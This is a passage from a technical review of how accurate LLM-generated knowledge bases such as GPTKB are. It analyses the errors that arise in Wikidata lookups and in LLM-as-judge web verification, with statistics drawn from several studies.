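Better models probably account for some of the rise in the last column of the table. When Hu and colleagues compared three models on about 20,000 entities each, the verifiable share was 80% for GPT-4o-mini, 95% for Llama-3.1-70B and 98% for GPT-4o. But the method also changed. People checked GPTKB 2.0 and had a short description of each entity, whereas the judge for the first version had only the search results for a name. GPTKB 2.0 is also much smaller than v1.5, with 1.6 million entities instead of 6.1 million, so the procedure may not have reached entities as obscure.

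"Verifiable" also means slightly different things in the two methods. A check by name alone is easy to pass, because a search for "John Martin" will find somebody of that name. GPTKB 2.0 describes its John Martin as a statesman who represented South Carolina in the Continental Congress, and the checkers, who had that description, rated him only as plausible.

### What GPTKB contains and Wikidata lacks

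Many real entities in GPTKB can be missing from Wikidata because the two cover different things. Ghosh and colleagues found that people make up 19% of the entities in GPTKB v1.5, while films and companies together make up about 4%. In Wikidata, people make up only 10% of the items, far fewer than scholarly articles, and astronomical objects make up 7%. Wikidata is many times larger, but much of the difference comes from kinds of items that GPT-4.1 rarely mentioned.

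GPTKB's relations also differ from Wikidata's. GPTKB v1.5 has many statements about achievements, including almost a million with the relation "notable for". In the first GPTKB, Hu and colleagues found 342,000 triples about historical significance, 84,000 about art styles and 24,000 about hobbies, and they report that Wikidata doesn't model these properties. The absence of such triples from Wikidata is therefore no evidence that they are false, even when the subject is famous.

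Other differences depend on the particular model. GPTKB v1.5 labels more people as female than as male, at a ratio of 1.16 to 1, while Wikidata has only about one woman for every five men. But GPTKB v1.5 gives a gender for only about 22% of its people, so the ratio doesn't establish that GPT-4.1 has information about more women than men. GPTKB 2.0, by contrast, has about 70,000 people labelled male and 34,000 labelled female.

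An entity's rarity in GPTKB 2.0 is of little help in predicting whether Wikidata has it. Hu and colleagues find that 62.5% of the entities absent from Wikidata occur only once in GPTKB 2.0, compared with 55.6% of all its entities. These figures imply that about 52% of the entities that are in Wikidata also occur only once.

### Absent facts about books

Checking entities doesn't show whether the missing *facts* are true. Parović, Li and Du (2025) did the best hand check of those facts in *Generating Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs from Large Language Models*. They built graphs about books and landmarks from two open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The model first named 20 pairs for each relation, such as books and their authors. It then filled in each book's other details, including publisher, genre and characters, and named ten more books for each pair, for example by the same author. They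 alternated the last two steps until Llama's graph about books had 26,466 entities.

They used the word "precision" for the share of the graph that they could find in Wikidata, which amounts to the closed-world assumption. By this measure, 59% of Llama's facts about books were right, counting only books that Wikidata has. They then took 30 unmatched facts for each of six relations and checked all 180 by hand:

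- 77 were wrong;
- 65 were right, but Wikidata had them in a different form or wording;
- 38 were right and missing from Wikidata.

Of the facts counted as errors, 57% were true. The matching program had failed to recognise 65 of the supposed errors because they were worded differently, so these were not really missing. Of the remaining 115, only 38 (33%) were true.

That is a much lower share than for GPTKB's absent entities, and the formula from the previous section helps to explain why. If the 180 facts are representative of all the unmatched ones, about 82% of Llama's facts about these books are true, and Wikidata has about 90% of the true ones. With *c* that high, most absent facts should be false, as they were here. The calculation is rough, because the sample gives equal weight to each relation and comes from the last round, but it shows that the same lookup result can mean different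 things. A fact's absence from Wikidata is a reason to doubt it when the book is there with its author and publisher filled in, but is hardly evidence when the whole book is missing.

Some of the true facts conflicted with a value in Wikidata. For example, Llama gave Terry Fallis as the author of *The High Road*, and the researchers marked this as correct. They had retrieved Edna O'Brien from Wikidata, presumably as the author of a different book with the same title.

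### Rare entities and later rounds

Researchers generally expect a model's accuracy to fall as the procedure moves from famous entities to obscure ones, mainly because obscure entities appear less often in the training text. Thousands of documents may state who wrote a famous novel, while only two or three may mention a minor character in a forgotten one. The model learns facts about that character less reliably, but it can still produce a fluent answer of the right type.

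The procedure can increase the number of invented facts. Parović and colleagues always asked for ten more books, even if the author had written only one, in which case the model could reach ten only by making some up. They describe this as the step most prone to invention. The first step also produced repetitions and invented pairs when they asked for 50 or 100 pairs instead of 20. An invented book can then become the subject of further requests, and everything the model adds about it will also be false.

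Models also invent entities by continuing a series of similar names. The first GPTKB includes the fictional characters Officer K.I.T.T. XV and Officer K.I.T.T. XVI, as well as Agent 71 and Agent 72, which GPT-4o-mini apparently produced by counting upwards. In Giordano and Razniewski's runs on ancient Babylon, Llama 4 Scout generated Wikidata-style identifiers as if they were entities, and many of these identifiers were invented.

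The measurements of this decline are less consistent than the explanations. In Llama's graph about books, which had only 309 entities after the first round, more than 80% of the entities of most types were in Wikidata at that point. By the fourth round the overall share was 52%, and the researchers concluded that inventions had increased. They probably had, but the falling share isn't enough to show it, because it would also fall if the model stayed accurate and moved on to real books that Wikidata lacks.

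Something similar seems to have happened in GPTKB v1.5. Ghosh and colleagues checked 100 triples and 100 entities from each layer against the web. The share of entities that were in Wikidata fell clearly with depth, but the accuracy of the triples did not decline significantly. With only 100 triples per layer, the check could easily have missed a drop of a few percentage points, but not a steep one.

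The first GPTKB lies between these two cases. The share of verifiable entities fell from layer to layer and levelled off at about 70% in the tenth, where just over 20% of entities were in Wikidata. Even if all of those were verifiable, at least around 60% of the entities missing from Wikidata in that layer were verifiable too.

GPTKB probably held up better than the graph about books partly because its prompt allowed the model to give few facts or none. GPT-4o-mini returned facts for only half of the 5.8 million names it was given. A procedure that asks for ten items every time doesn't allow the model to give fewer. The two graphs also came from different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the prompt.

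Repeating a run gives another indication of how reliable a model's knowledge of an entity is. Giordano and Razniewski ran the Babylon topic ten times with identical settings and measured how closely the names in different runs matched, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.51 for the quarter of entities with the most statements in Wikidata and 0.22 for entities not in Wikidata. Differences in wording explain part of this gap, which narrowed to 72% against 49% when they also counted names with nearly the same meaning. An entity that appears in only one run may be a guess, or it may be real and missing from the other runs by chance.

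### Real entities with false facts

Even if every entity in a knowledge base existed, many of the facts about them could be false. The first GPTKB has an entry for Jorge Cham, the cartoonist who draws *PHD Comics*. An existence check would pass this entry because he is real. Most of the triples about him are correct, but Hu and colleagues point out that GPT-4o-mini made up his spouse.

The most common errors seem to be wrong objects that are related to the right answer. Ghosh and colleagues checked random triples from GPTKB v1.5 by hand until they had 50 that they could not verify as correct. In 32 of these, the object was wrong, usually in this way. For example, GPT-4.1 gave William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, although by the researchers' account he had represented the 17th. Another nine triples had subjects that were non-existent, ambiguous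 or very obscure, so removing every invented entity would have removed at most nine of the 50. The last nine had a relation that made no sense, probably because the program had merged relations that only looked alike.

The figures for the whole of GPTKB v1.5 are consistent with this. The web check found 85.3% of the entities verifiable but only 75.5% of the triples true. The gap was far wider in the first GPTKB, where 74% of the entities were verifiable and 31% of the triples were true, although the judge marked most of the other triples as plausible rather than false.

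The share of absent entities that exist limits how accurate the facts about them can be. If that share is 90.5% in GPTKB 2.0, all facts about the nonexistent entities are false, and every entity has the same number of facts, then at most 90.5% of the facts can be true. If the model were right in 80% of its statements about the real but obscure entities, overall accuracy would be about 72%.

The results by layer suggest that facts about absent entities in GPTKB v1.5 are not much less accurate than the others. Absent entities make up a growing share of the deeper layers, so if facts about them were far less accurate, the accuracy of the triples should have fallen with depth, but Ghosh and colleagues saw no such fall. This evidence is indirect because the deeper layers differ in other ways, such as the kinds of entity they contain. A direct test would require someone to check a sample of triples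 about absent entities.

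## When the fact is in Wikidata but the lookup fails

In the earlier formula, the chance *c* that a program finds a true generated fact in Wikidata equals *g* × *m*, where *g* is the chance that Wikidata contains the fact and *m* is the chance that the program finds it if it is there. Parović and colleagues checked unmatched facts about books by hand and found that 65 of the 103 true ones were in Wikidata under a different wording, so a low *m* can cause more misses than a low *g*.

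In the earlier example with 90% accuracy and *c* = 0.95, only 31% of the absent facts were true. If Wikidata has 95% of the true facts but the program finds only 60% of those, *c* falls to 0.57 and the share of absent facts that are true rises to 79%. Someone who knew how complete Wikidata was, but not how many of its facts the program missed, would wrongly conclude that most of the absent facts were false.

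### The four steps of a lookup

The program must first link the names in the triple to Wikidata items. For (*Hamlet*, author, William Shakespeare), it sends "Hamlet" and "William Shakespeare" to Wikidata's search function, which compares each name with the items' labels (their main names) and aliases and returns a list of candidates. The simplest programs take the first candidate.

In *Using Large Language Models for Knowledge Engineering (LLMKE)*, Zhang, Reklos and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to supply answers for 21 relations in a competition that required both the right answer and its Wikidata identifier. Taking the first search result led to linking errors in 13 of the relations. For example, when a model correctly named mercury as part of a chemical compound, the program linked it to the planet. An evaluation that compares identifiers would count this right answer as wrong.

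The researchers fixed some of these errors with hard-coded exceptions, such as always choosing the element for "mercury". For other relations, they searched the candidates' descriptions for a keyword or had a language model read the descriptions and choose. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by about 0.03 on average. But choosing better among the candidates only helps if the search returns the right item, and it won't if the model uses a name that Wikidata has neither as a label nor as an alias.

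Namesakes can also make a false claim look true. The mother of Guidobaldo II della Rovere, a duke of Urbino, was named Eleonora Gonzaga, and so was a Holy Roman Empress who lived a century later. If a model generated the false claim that the duke's mother married Emperor Ferdinand II, a program that linked her name to the empress would find the marriage in Wikidata and mark the claim as supported.

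The second step is to map the relation to a property. A relation called "born in" can mean a place or a year, which are separate properties in Wikidata, and a program that picks the wrong one finds nothing. A lookup can also fail because of the relation's direction. Wikidata records authorship on the item for the book, so a program that looks for (Shakespeare, wrote, *Hamlet*) on Shakespeare's item has to reverse the triple first. The program can't rely on the model to generate both directions. Hu and colleagues found that only 8,000 of the 318,000 spouse triples in the first GPTKB also appeared in reverse, and only 6,000 of the 61,000 parent-company triples had a matching subsidiary triple.

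A program that ignores direction makes the opposite mistake of confirming false claims. For example, it would use the statement that Plato influenced Aristotle to confirm that Aristotle influenced Plato.

Some relations have no matching Wikidata property. GPTKB 2.0 contains the triple (Chemnitz, distanceToDresden, 75km), in which the model has put one of the cities in the relation's name. Wikidata has no property for distance to Dresden, so the program should return "undecided". If it uses the closest property instead, it may confirm a different claim. For example, mapping "hobby" to "occupation" would confirm that a professional violinist plays the violin as a hobby.

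In the third step the program runs a query, usually in the query language SPARQL. The simplest queries return only the statements with the best rank for each property, according to *Wikibase/Indexing/RDF Dump Format*, the documentation for Wikidata's exported data. If editors have marked one value as preferred, the query omits the values with normal rank, even though these may be correct too. Teaching slides from UMBC, a university in Maryland, use Donald Trump's marriages as an example. The simple query returns only his current wife, so a lookup would report his marriage to Ivana Trump as not found.

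A fuller query returns statements of every rank, including deprecated ones. Wikidata has two death dates for the novelist Honoré de Balzac, 18 and 19 August 1850, and editors have deprecated the second. A program that ignores the ranks will confirm either date.

The query can also go to the wrong service, since scholarly works now have a separate query service. Lubiana, Rasberry and Mietchen (2025), in *The Wikidata Query Service Split and its Impact on the Scholarly Graph*, count about 77 million items in the main service and 45 million in the scholarly one, which includes theses. The split didn't affect the search function used in the first step, so a program can link a thesis to the right item and then find nothing about it in the main service.

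Finally, the program has to compare the value it found with the generated one. Simple queries return quantities as bare numbers, without units. The Zugspitze is 2,962 metres high, so a program that compares only the numbers would reject a correct answer of 9,718 feet and accept a wrong answer of 2,962 feet. Wikidata's developers have yet to settle how simple queries should show units, and Wikimedia's task for this, *Decide how to represent quantities with units in the "truthy" RDF mapping*, is open but stalled. In the meantime, a program can request the full value, which includes the unit and often a conversion to a standard one such as metres.

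The simple form of a date always looks like a full date, even if Wikidata has only the year. In one example in the documentation, an event 13 billion years ago is dated 1 January. An invented birthday of 1 January could therefore match an entry that records only the year. BC years are also off by one, because the export format writes 1 BC as year 0. Julius Caesar's death in 44 BC becomes −43, and a program that reads this as 43 BC will mark 44 BC as wrong and 43 BC as correct.

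Places differ in how specific they are. *KnowCoder* (2024), a project that teaches language models the definitions of relations, describes a birthplace as the most specific location known, such as a hospital instead of a city. Its examples vary, from Berlin for Frederick the Great to only China for Sima Zhao, a third-century general. If a model generates a region and Wikidata has a city in it, an exact comparison fails, but the rule that accepted Hawaii for Honolulu solves this. But a program should not accept any two places in the same region, or it would confirm Boston as Vannevar Bush's birthplace because Boston and Everett, where he was born, are both in Massachusetts.

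A mismatch can also remain when all four steps work. GPT-4 named Exor as Ferrari's parent company, which agreed with Wikipedia and with Ferrari's own report for 2021. Zhang and colleagues found an outdated answer in Wikidata, so better software would not have prevented the mismatch.

### Checking 76 facts from GPT-4.1

*Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán and Puente, 2026) shows how these errors affect a real evaluation. The two researchers wanted to build expert systems, programs that answer questions from explicit facts and rules, without interviewing experts. Their program prompts a language model for concepts related to a topic and the relations between them, then does the same for each new concept. It writes the answers as facts in the programming language Prolog, where the authorship of *Hamlet* might be written as `written_by(hamlet,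 william_shakespeare)`. People can read and correct these facts, and a Prolog program can draw conclusions from them.

In the first of two tests of the content, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to generate files on 25 topics from history, literature and philosophy, including Plato, the French Revolution and H. P. Lovecraft. They drew ten lines at random from each file of nearly 300 lines and checked these 250 lines by hand against encyclopedias and academic sources. They judged 248 (99.2%) to be correct. The two errors were a malformed year in a line about Thomas Aquinas and a relation that referred back to itself. In the same kind of test, GPT-4.1 produced 249 correct lines out of 250.

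The second test was an automatic lookup in Wikidata. It used GPT-4.1's files on four other topics: William Shakespeare, Jane Austen, Karl Marx and the Second World War. From these the researchers took 76 facts that used one of six relations. Their program turned each Prolog name into ordinary words, sent it to Wikidata's search function and then ran a query for the relation. The results were:

- 36 facts confirmed (47.4%);
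- 26 for which the program failed to link a name to the right item (34.2%);
- 13 not found in Wikidata (17.1%);
- 1 with a relation that the program didn't support (1.3%).

Garrido-Merchán and Puente inspected the 26 linking failures by hand and concluded that 24 were not factual errors. In their example, the program had linked "Hamlet" to the 1948 film instead of the play, so it did not find Shakespeare as the author. Their explanation also seems to contain a linking error, because the identifier they give for the film, Q5084, is Wikidata's item for hamlets, the small villages.

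They then calculated a "corrected accuracy" of 96.8%, or 60/62. The numerator is the 36 confirmed facts plus the 24 rescued ones, and the denominator is those 36 plus all 26 linking failures. This calculation leaves out the other 14 facts. Accuracy on the full set of 76 would be between 79%, if all 14 were false, and 97%, if all were true. The true figure is probably near the top of that range, given how well GPT-4.1 did in the hand check, but the lookup can't establish that.

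The researchers rechecked facts that the program had failed to confirm, which could only raise the accuracy. They don't report rechecking the 36 confirmed facts, so any false matches among them still count as correct.

Still, the numbers give a rough idea of *m*. If Wikidata has the 24 rescued facts, the program found 36 of at least 60 true facts it could have found, or at most 60%. These were facts about some of the best-known people and events in history. Famous works may be harder to link than obscure ones, because they share their titles with films, operas and editions.

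The results for each relation fit this explanation fairly well:

| Relation | Confirmed | Facts | Researchers' comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in (year) | 11 | 12 | High accuracy |
| Died in (year) | 9 | 9 | Perfect when found |
| Written by | 9 | 18 | Trouble with linking |
| Published in | 5 | 11 | Confusion of editions |
| Located in | 5 | 8 | Good accuracy |
| Influenced by | 0 | 9 | Wikidata incomplete |

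These rows add up to 39 confirmed facts out of 67, but the overall result is 36 out of 76. Omitted relations can't explain the difference, because the rows already contain more confirmed facts than the overall result. The table is only a rough guide, but its rows differ widely. Birth and death years did well, presumably because a person's full name is easier to link than a book's title and a year is easy to compare. Publication years did worse, probably because a book can have several editions, each with its own year.

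The researchers attribute the zero for influence to gaps in Wikidata. They may be right, since editors record influences much less systematically than birth dates. But a program that linked the names wrongly or reversed the relation would also produce a zero. Only checking the nine facts on Wikidata's own pages could show which explanation is correct.

### Why 99.2% and 47.4% don't conflict

The researchers consider the corrected 96.8% consistent with the hand check. However, the 99.2% is for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the 47.4% is for GPT-4.1, and the two tests cover different topics. Nobody checked the same facts both ways, so the study can't show how often the lookup and a person would agree.

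The tests also sampled different kinds of statement. The lookup used only relations with a definite answer, such as a year or an author, while the hand check drew from all the lines in a file. For every new concept, the program adds one line that declares it to be a concept and another that relates it to the concept it came from. Such lines can hardly be false, for example that the theory of forms is a concept or that it is related to Plato. Other lines are instructions that Prolog needs, not facts. The study doesn't report how many of the 250 lines were of these types, but each one makes a high score easier to reach.

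The 99.2% is an estimate of accuracy, while the 47.4% is the share of facts that were true, that Wikidata had and that the program found. With no false matches, that share is *p* × *g* × *m*, where *p* is the model's accuracy, *g* is the share of its true facts that Wikidata has, and *m* is the share of those that the program finds. For example, a model that is 98% accurate would score about 47% if Wikidata had 80% of its true facts and the program found 60% of those. Reporting that score as the model's accuracy would count gaps in Wikidata and failed lookups as model errors.

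The check's coverage and reliability, as defined earlier, depend on how one classifies the 26 linking failures. Garrido-Merchán and Puente also call them "contradicted". If the program returned that verdict, it decided 62 of the 76 facts, but at most 38 of its decisions were right (the 36 confirmed facts and the two apparent errors), so its reliability was at most 61%. If it had returned "undecided" whenever it couldn't link a name with confidence, its coverage would have been 47%, but its verdicts could all have been right. For a lookup with weak linking, "undecided" is clearly the better default.

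### How the matching rule changes GPTKB's overlap with Wikidata

The same problem affects the claim that a knowledge base contains many entities unknown to Wikidata. In the first GPTKB, an entity is just a name, so the number of new entities depends on which names count as a match. Hu and colleagues drew 2,000 subjects at random and found a Wikidata item with exactly the same label for 24%. For another 6.5%, Wikidata's search returned an item with a similar or paraphrased name. They describe the remaining 69.5% as apparently new.

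Elsewhere in the paper, a table gives the share of entities in Wikidata as 37%, a weighted average over the layers. Another table gives 78%, but only for the first five layers, where the entities are better known. The 24%, 30.5% and 37% figures all describe the whole knowledge base. Of its 2.9 million entities, 24% is about 700,000 and 37% is about 1.07 million, so some 380,000 entities count as new under the lower figure but not under the higher one.

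The paper doesn't explain why the last figure, 37%, is higher than 30.5%. It comes from a different sample, and the matching may have been more lenient. If that sample contained about 1,000 entities, as the paper's web check did, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

Exact label matching can be too strict. The first GPTKB has separate entries for "The Elbe River", "River Elbe", "Elbe River", "river Elbe" and "Elbe". At most one of these can be identical to Wikidata's label, so exact matching counts at least four of the five as new, although they are all the same river. But it also counts namesakes as matches, so the 24% is not a reliable minimum.

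The estimate that at least 59% of the absent entities in the first GPTKB exist also depends on this choice, because it uses the 37% figure. With 24%, the same calculation gives at least 66%. By either estimate, most of the absent entities are real.

The comparison of 41 triples about Vannevar Bush avoids the worst of these problems because it is clear which person is meant. More than ten of the triples were missing from Wikidata, so at most 30 (73%) were there. Hu and colleagues note in a footnote that an exact comparison is difficult because relation names don't align perfectly and GPTKB's objects are much wordier than Wikidata's.

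Checkers have to decide what counts as the same fact. Vannevar Bush headed the Office of Scientific Research and Development, a US government agency, during the Second World War. If Wikidata records that post, a lenient checker could say that it already contains his affiliation with the government, while a strict one would require a statement that names the government itself. GPTKB looks more novel if only exact equivalents count than if everything Wikidata implies counts too.

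The total of 41 is also partly due to chance. When the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini about Bush 100 times, 52 of the answers had about 21 triples each and another 32 had about 38. A shorter answer might have had a different share of facts in Wikidata, if the model tends to give the best-known facts first. The example shows what kinds of fact are missing, but we can't use it to estimate how much of GPTKB is new.

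### What identifiers and descriptions repair

GPTKB 2.0 addresses the problem of names when the facts are generated. Like Wikidata, it gives each entity an identifier, a label, a description and a list of aliases. It has one entry called Munich for the capital of Bavaria, with the alias München, and another for the 2005 historical thriller. Every later request about an entity includes its description, so that GPT-5.1 doesn't list the city's population among the facts about the film.

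When a new name comes up during construction, the program retrieves the five existing entities with the most similar names. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, reads their descriptions along with the triple that contained the new name, and decides whether one of them is the same entity. If the triple lists Munich as a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric, the model can rule out the city. GPT-5.1 then writes a description for the new entity, which the program uses to search again among entities with exactly the same name. The second search is necessary for very common names. GPTKB 2.0 has 309 different entities called "Faculty of Law", and the right one may not be among the first five candidates.

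The program reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities. It also separated about 132,000 entities that shared some 41,000 names. This brought the number of Eurozone members closer to the actual 21, from 365 in a version that identifies entities by name alone to 30 in GPTKB 2.0. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining excess to the difficulty of separating countries from their governments.

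Before disambiguation, a lookup could have failed for many of those 365 entities. If a country appears under five names and the program matches only one, it reports one fact as supported and four as missing from Wikidata, although all five are the same true fact. Merging the names removes the four errors.

The merging is good but not perfect. The researchers checked 100 decisions of each type by hand:

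| Decision | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Same name, treated as one entity | 98 |
| Different names, treated as one entity | 91 |
| Same name, kept as separate entities | 100 |
| Different names, kept as separate entities | 95 |

The last figure may be slightly too high, because the checkers looked for duplicates only among the 20 entities with the most similar names. The weakest result is for merging different names. In one such error, the program merged GSettings, an interface that Linux applications use to read their settings, with dconf, the system that usually stores them. One of the two errors in the first row was confusing the two Eleonora Gonzagas. A wrong merge is worse for verification than a missed one, because it attaches facts about one entity to another and can make a true statement false.

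Relations are harder to clean up than entities. GPTKB 2.0 still has about 208,000 relations, far too many to map to Wikidata by hand. Only 89% of the merged relations in the sample belonged together.

GPTKB 2.0 uses its own identifiers, such as E21335 for Munich, and doesn't link them to Wikidata, so a program still has to search for the right item. It can now try every alias, so it misses fewer items, and compare GPTKB's description with Wikidata's, which helps it reject namesakes. Hu and colleagues don't measure how much this improves a lookup. The nearest figure is the gain of 0.03 that Zhang and colleagues achieved, but that average includes relations with no ambiguous names, so the benefit for people and creative works could be considerably larger. Descriptions don't help with the later steps, so a program that has found the right mountain can still compare a height in metres with one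 in feet.

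## Checking facts against web text with a language model as judge

A program can check a fact by searching the web for it, collecting some passages and asking a second language model, the judge, whether they support it. Web text covers far more facts than Wikidata, and a web search doesn't need the right identifiers, property and units, as a Wikidata lookup does.

### How the check works

Adam and Kliegr (2024), in *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs*, designed a procedure of this kind to find missing references for Wikidata. Their program starts with statements that have no reference although Wikidata's rules require one. For Václav Havel, the Czech writer and president, it found 53 of them, including the claim that he received the Gottlieb Duttweiler Prize. For each statement, the program then:

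1. searches Google for the subject, relation and object together, leaving out Wikipedia, and takes the top five results;
2. splits each page into paragraphs and discards the very short ones;
3. shows the judge, Llama 3 70B, one paragraph at a time until a paragraph supports the statement or the page ends.

The judge chooses one of three answers: the paragraph contains direct proof, it contains some indications that the statement is true, or the statement can't be inferred from it. Only direct proof counts as support. For the statement that Havel won the Duttweiler Prize, the process took about 15 seconds and found support on two pages. One was a LinkedIn post celebrating IBM's win, which mentioned Havel as an earlier winner.

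A language model can't judge a fact well if the search returns irrelevant pages. For the first GPTKB, Hu and colleagues adapted Adam and Kliegr's prompt but searched only for the subject and object. That should work for a birthplace, because a page that mentions both Vannevar Bush and Everett is probably about where he was born. But 64 million of the 101 million triples have a literal as their object, such as a date or a number. One of these is (Jorge Cham, children, 2), and a search for "Jorge Cham 2" is unlikely to find a page about the cartoonist's family.

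Shami, Marchesin and Silvello (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation*, search much more extensively. In their benchmark, FactCheck, a language model turns each triple into an ordinary sentence and writes up to ten questions about it. The program searches Google for the sentence and the three most relevant questions, keeps up to 100 results per search, and gives the judge excerpts from the ten best pages. It collected about 155 pages per fact on average. Downloading the pages for a fact took almost six minutes, while judging it took less than three seconds.

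### Supported by a text, and true

As with Vannevar Bush's date of death, a judge can read its source correctly and still give the wrong verdict on the fact. Some researchers therefore score support and truth separately. In *Beyond Chunk-Local Extraction* (2026), three people rated 100 triples, first on whether the triple was correct and then on whether a cited passage contained direct evidence for it. The raters had to ignore what they already knew, which is difficult for people too, for example when they recognise the novel a passage comes from. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with the majority of the raters about equally well on both questions. Its kappa was 0.77 for correctness and 0.78 for evidence, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

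Havel also received the Concordia Prize. Llama 3 70B wrongly rejected this fact when Adam and Kliegr gave it no text, but correctly confirmed it when they gave it a web page that listed his awards. The page was a birth chart on an astrology site, though, and one of the "awards" it listed was "participant in the resistance and resistance against communism". That reads like a database label, so the site may well have copied the list from Wikidata. If it did, the page was not independent evidence for the fact. Leaving Wikipedia out of the search doesn't remove such copies.

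A judge that answers from memory has a similar problem. It may have learned the same mistake from the same pages as the model that generated the fact. It has probably also learned least about obscure subjects, where a check would be most useful. Researchers therefore tell the judge to use only the text provided, but the instruction doesn't always work. In one of Adam and Kliegr's examples, a version of GPT-4 was asked whether an article about night-time lights on Chesapeake Bay supports the statement that bioluminescence is different from phosphorescence. The judge wrote that the passage didn't mention phosphorescence, defined phosphorescence from memory, and then confirmed the statement. The statement is true, but the article didn't support it. Adam and Kliegr say that more research is needed to establish whether a prompt can suppress what a model has learned.

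### What 88% precision and 44% recall mean

Adam and Kliegr measured how well their judge reads by testing it on biomedical statements, such as a claim that a gene and a disease are positively correlated. They used 1,719 true statements, each with the abstract of the research article it came from, and made 1,719 false ones by replacing the object. Llama 3 70B gave these verdicts:

| | Supported | Not supported |
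|---|---|---|
| True statements | 764 | 955 |
| False statements | 107 | 1,612 |

Of the 871 statements that the judge supported, 764 were true, so its precision was 88%. Its recall was 44%, because it supported only 764 of the 1,719 true statements. (Precision here describes the judge's positive verdicts, not the accuracy of a model's facts.)

Adam and Kliegr concluded that the method still needs human oversight. However, the 88% depends on half of the statements being false, a much larger share than in most of the generated facts discussed so far. The judge supported 44.4% of the true statements and 6.2% of the false ones. If 900 of 1,000 facts were true, a judge with the same rates would support 400 true facts and 6 false ones, so more than 98% of the facts it supported would be true. Of the 594 facts it did not support, 500 (84%) would also be true. A lack of support would therefore be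 weak evidence that a fact is false, as is absence from Wikidata.

Recall was low partly by design, because the researchers counted "some indications" as no support. It also varied by relation, from 58% for positive correlations to 25% for negative ones.

The test supplied the right abstract for every true statement, so it didn't measure the search. Adam and Kliegr consider 44% satisfactory because in practice a program may find several pages that state the same fact. If the judge's errors on different pages were independent, five such pages would raise its chance of confirming a true fact from 44% to 95%. But one positive paragraph is enough to confirm a fact, so five misleading pages would also raise its chance of confirming a false one from 6% to 27%. The errors won't be fully independent, so the real increases would be smaller.

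### Newer tests of judges

Newer models can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, at least when the models are given the right passage. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and three people judged 1,000 triples a program had extracted from climate research, each shown with the passage the program gave as evidence. Kappa was 0.64 to 0.70 between Gemini and each person, and 0.62 to 0.69 between the people.

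Gemini also matched the majority of the three people on 97.7% of the triples, but the kappa was only 0.80. Together, these figures imply that one verdict, presumably "supported", was given to about 94% of the triples, so a judge that approved everything would have matched the majority about that often.

Judges also differ in how strict they are. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared several of them with two people, who each checked a different set of claims made by AI search systems. GPT-5.2 agreed with the first person on 94% of claims but with the second on only 82%, and it rejected 12 claims that the second person accepted. Grok 4.1 Fast was more lenient, rejecting only 6 claims that the second person accepted and accepting 14 that this person rejected. Switching judges can therefore change the measured accuracy of a knowledge base by several percentage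 points even if the facts stay the same.

FactCheck tests the whole process, including the search, on 13,530 facts. They come from three existing test sets, drawn mainly from the knowledge graphs DBpedia, Freebase and YAGO. Shami and colleagues asked each judge for a verdict from memory and then gave it web text. They calculated separate F1 scores for recognising true facts and for recognising false ones. GPT-4o mini, with the simplest prompt for the test from memory, scored as follows:

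| Test set | Share of facts that are true | Memory: true / false facts | Web text: true / false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 54% | 0.52 / 0.72 | 0.91 / 0.90 |
| DBpedia | 85% | 0.56 / 0.31 | 0.75 / 0.37 |
| YAGO | 99% | 0.48 / 0.02 | 0.89 / 0.02 |

Web text helped a lot on FactBench, where the false facts are deliberately altered versions of true ones. On DBpedia the gains were smaller, and another judge, Gemma 2, got worse at recognising true facts (from 0.85 to 0.79). Shami and colleagues suspect that DBpedia's 1,092 different relations make it harder to find relevant pages. Another possible reason is that the correct answers refer to a 2015 copy of DBpedia, while a web page may describe a later situation.

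On YAGO, no judge scored above 0.03 for false facts. The researchers attribute this to a bias towards calling facts true, but that doesn't fit the scores very well. GPT-4o mini's scores with web text imply that it rejected roughly 260 true facts and caught only about three of the 14 or so false ones. It therefore rejected almost a fifth of a collection in which 1% of the facts are false, which is far more than a bias towards calling facts true would lead us to expect. The main difficulty is that false facts are so rare. Even if a judge caught all 14 and wrongly rejected just 1% of the true facts, half of its rejections would be wrong. Checks of other very accurate knowledge bases will have the same problem, however good the judge is at reading.

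FactCheck tested four open models with only 7 to 9 billion parameters and GPT-4o mini, which is also small and old, so today's judges should do better. It also required the judges to answer true or false, so a judge without any relevant text had to guess.

A majority vote among the four open models didn't consistently beat the best single model. With the simplest prompt, the models split two against two on 16% to 19% of the facts when they answered from memory, but on only 6% to 9% when they had web text. However, all four read the same pages, so a misleading page could lead all of them to the same wrong verdict. *BLADE* (2026) has a stricter rule and accepts a verdict only if three judges agree, each is at least 80% confident and each cites evidence. *BLADE* still warns that the panel isn't an independent standard of truth, because all of these systems respond to how plausible a statement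 sounds.

### GPTKB's automatic verdicts

For each version of GPTKB, the researchers had a judge check about 1,000 triples against the web:

| Version | Generating model | Evidence for the judge | True | Plausible | Implausible | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB | GPT-4o-mini | Five snippets from a fixed search | 31% | 61% | 1% | 7% |
| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | Five snippets from a fixed search | 75.5% | 5.0% | not used | 19.5% |
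| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | The judge's own searches and a description of the subject | 92.8% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Better generating models are only part of the explanation for the rise from 31% to 92.8%, because the check changed each time as well.

For v1.5, Ghosh and colleagues report using the same judge as before, Llama 3.1 70B, but with three possible verdicts instead of four. The share of plausible facts fell from 61% to 5%, while the share of false ones rose from 7% to 19.5%. It would be odd if GPT-4.1 really produced almost three times as many false statements as GPT-4o-mini. With fewer options, the judge may have marked facts as false that it would previously have labelled plausible. GPT-4.1's triples may also be more specific and so easier to contradict. If plausible facts count as correct, v1.5 (80.5%) even looks worse than the first GPTKB (92%). The 75.5% for true facts is better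 supported, since Hu and colleagues also found 75% in a small manual check.

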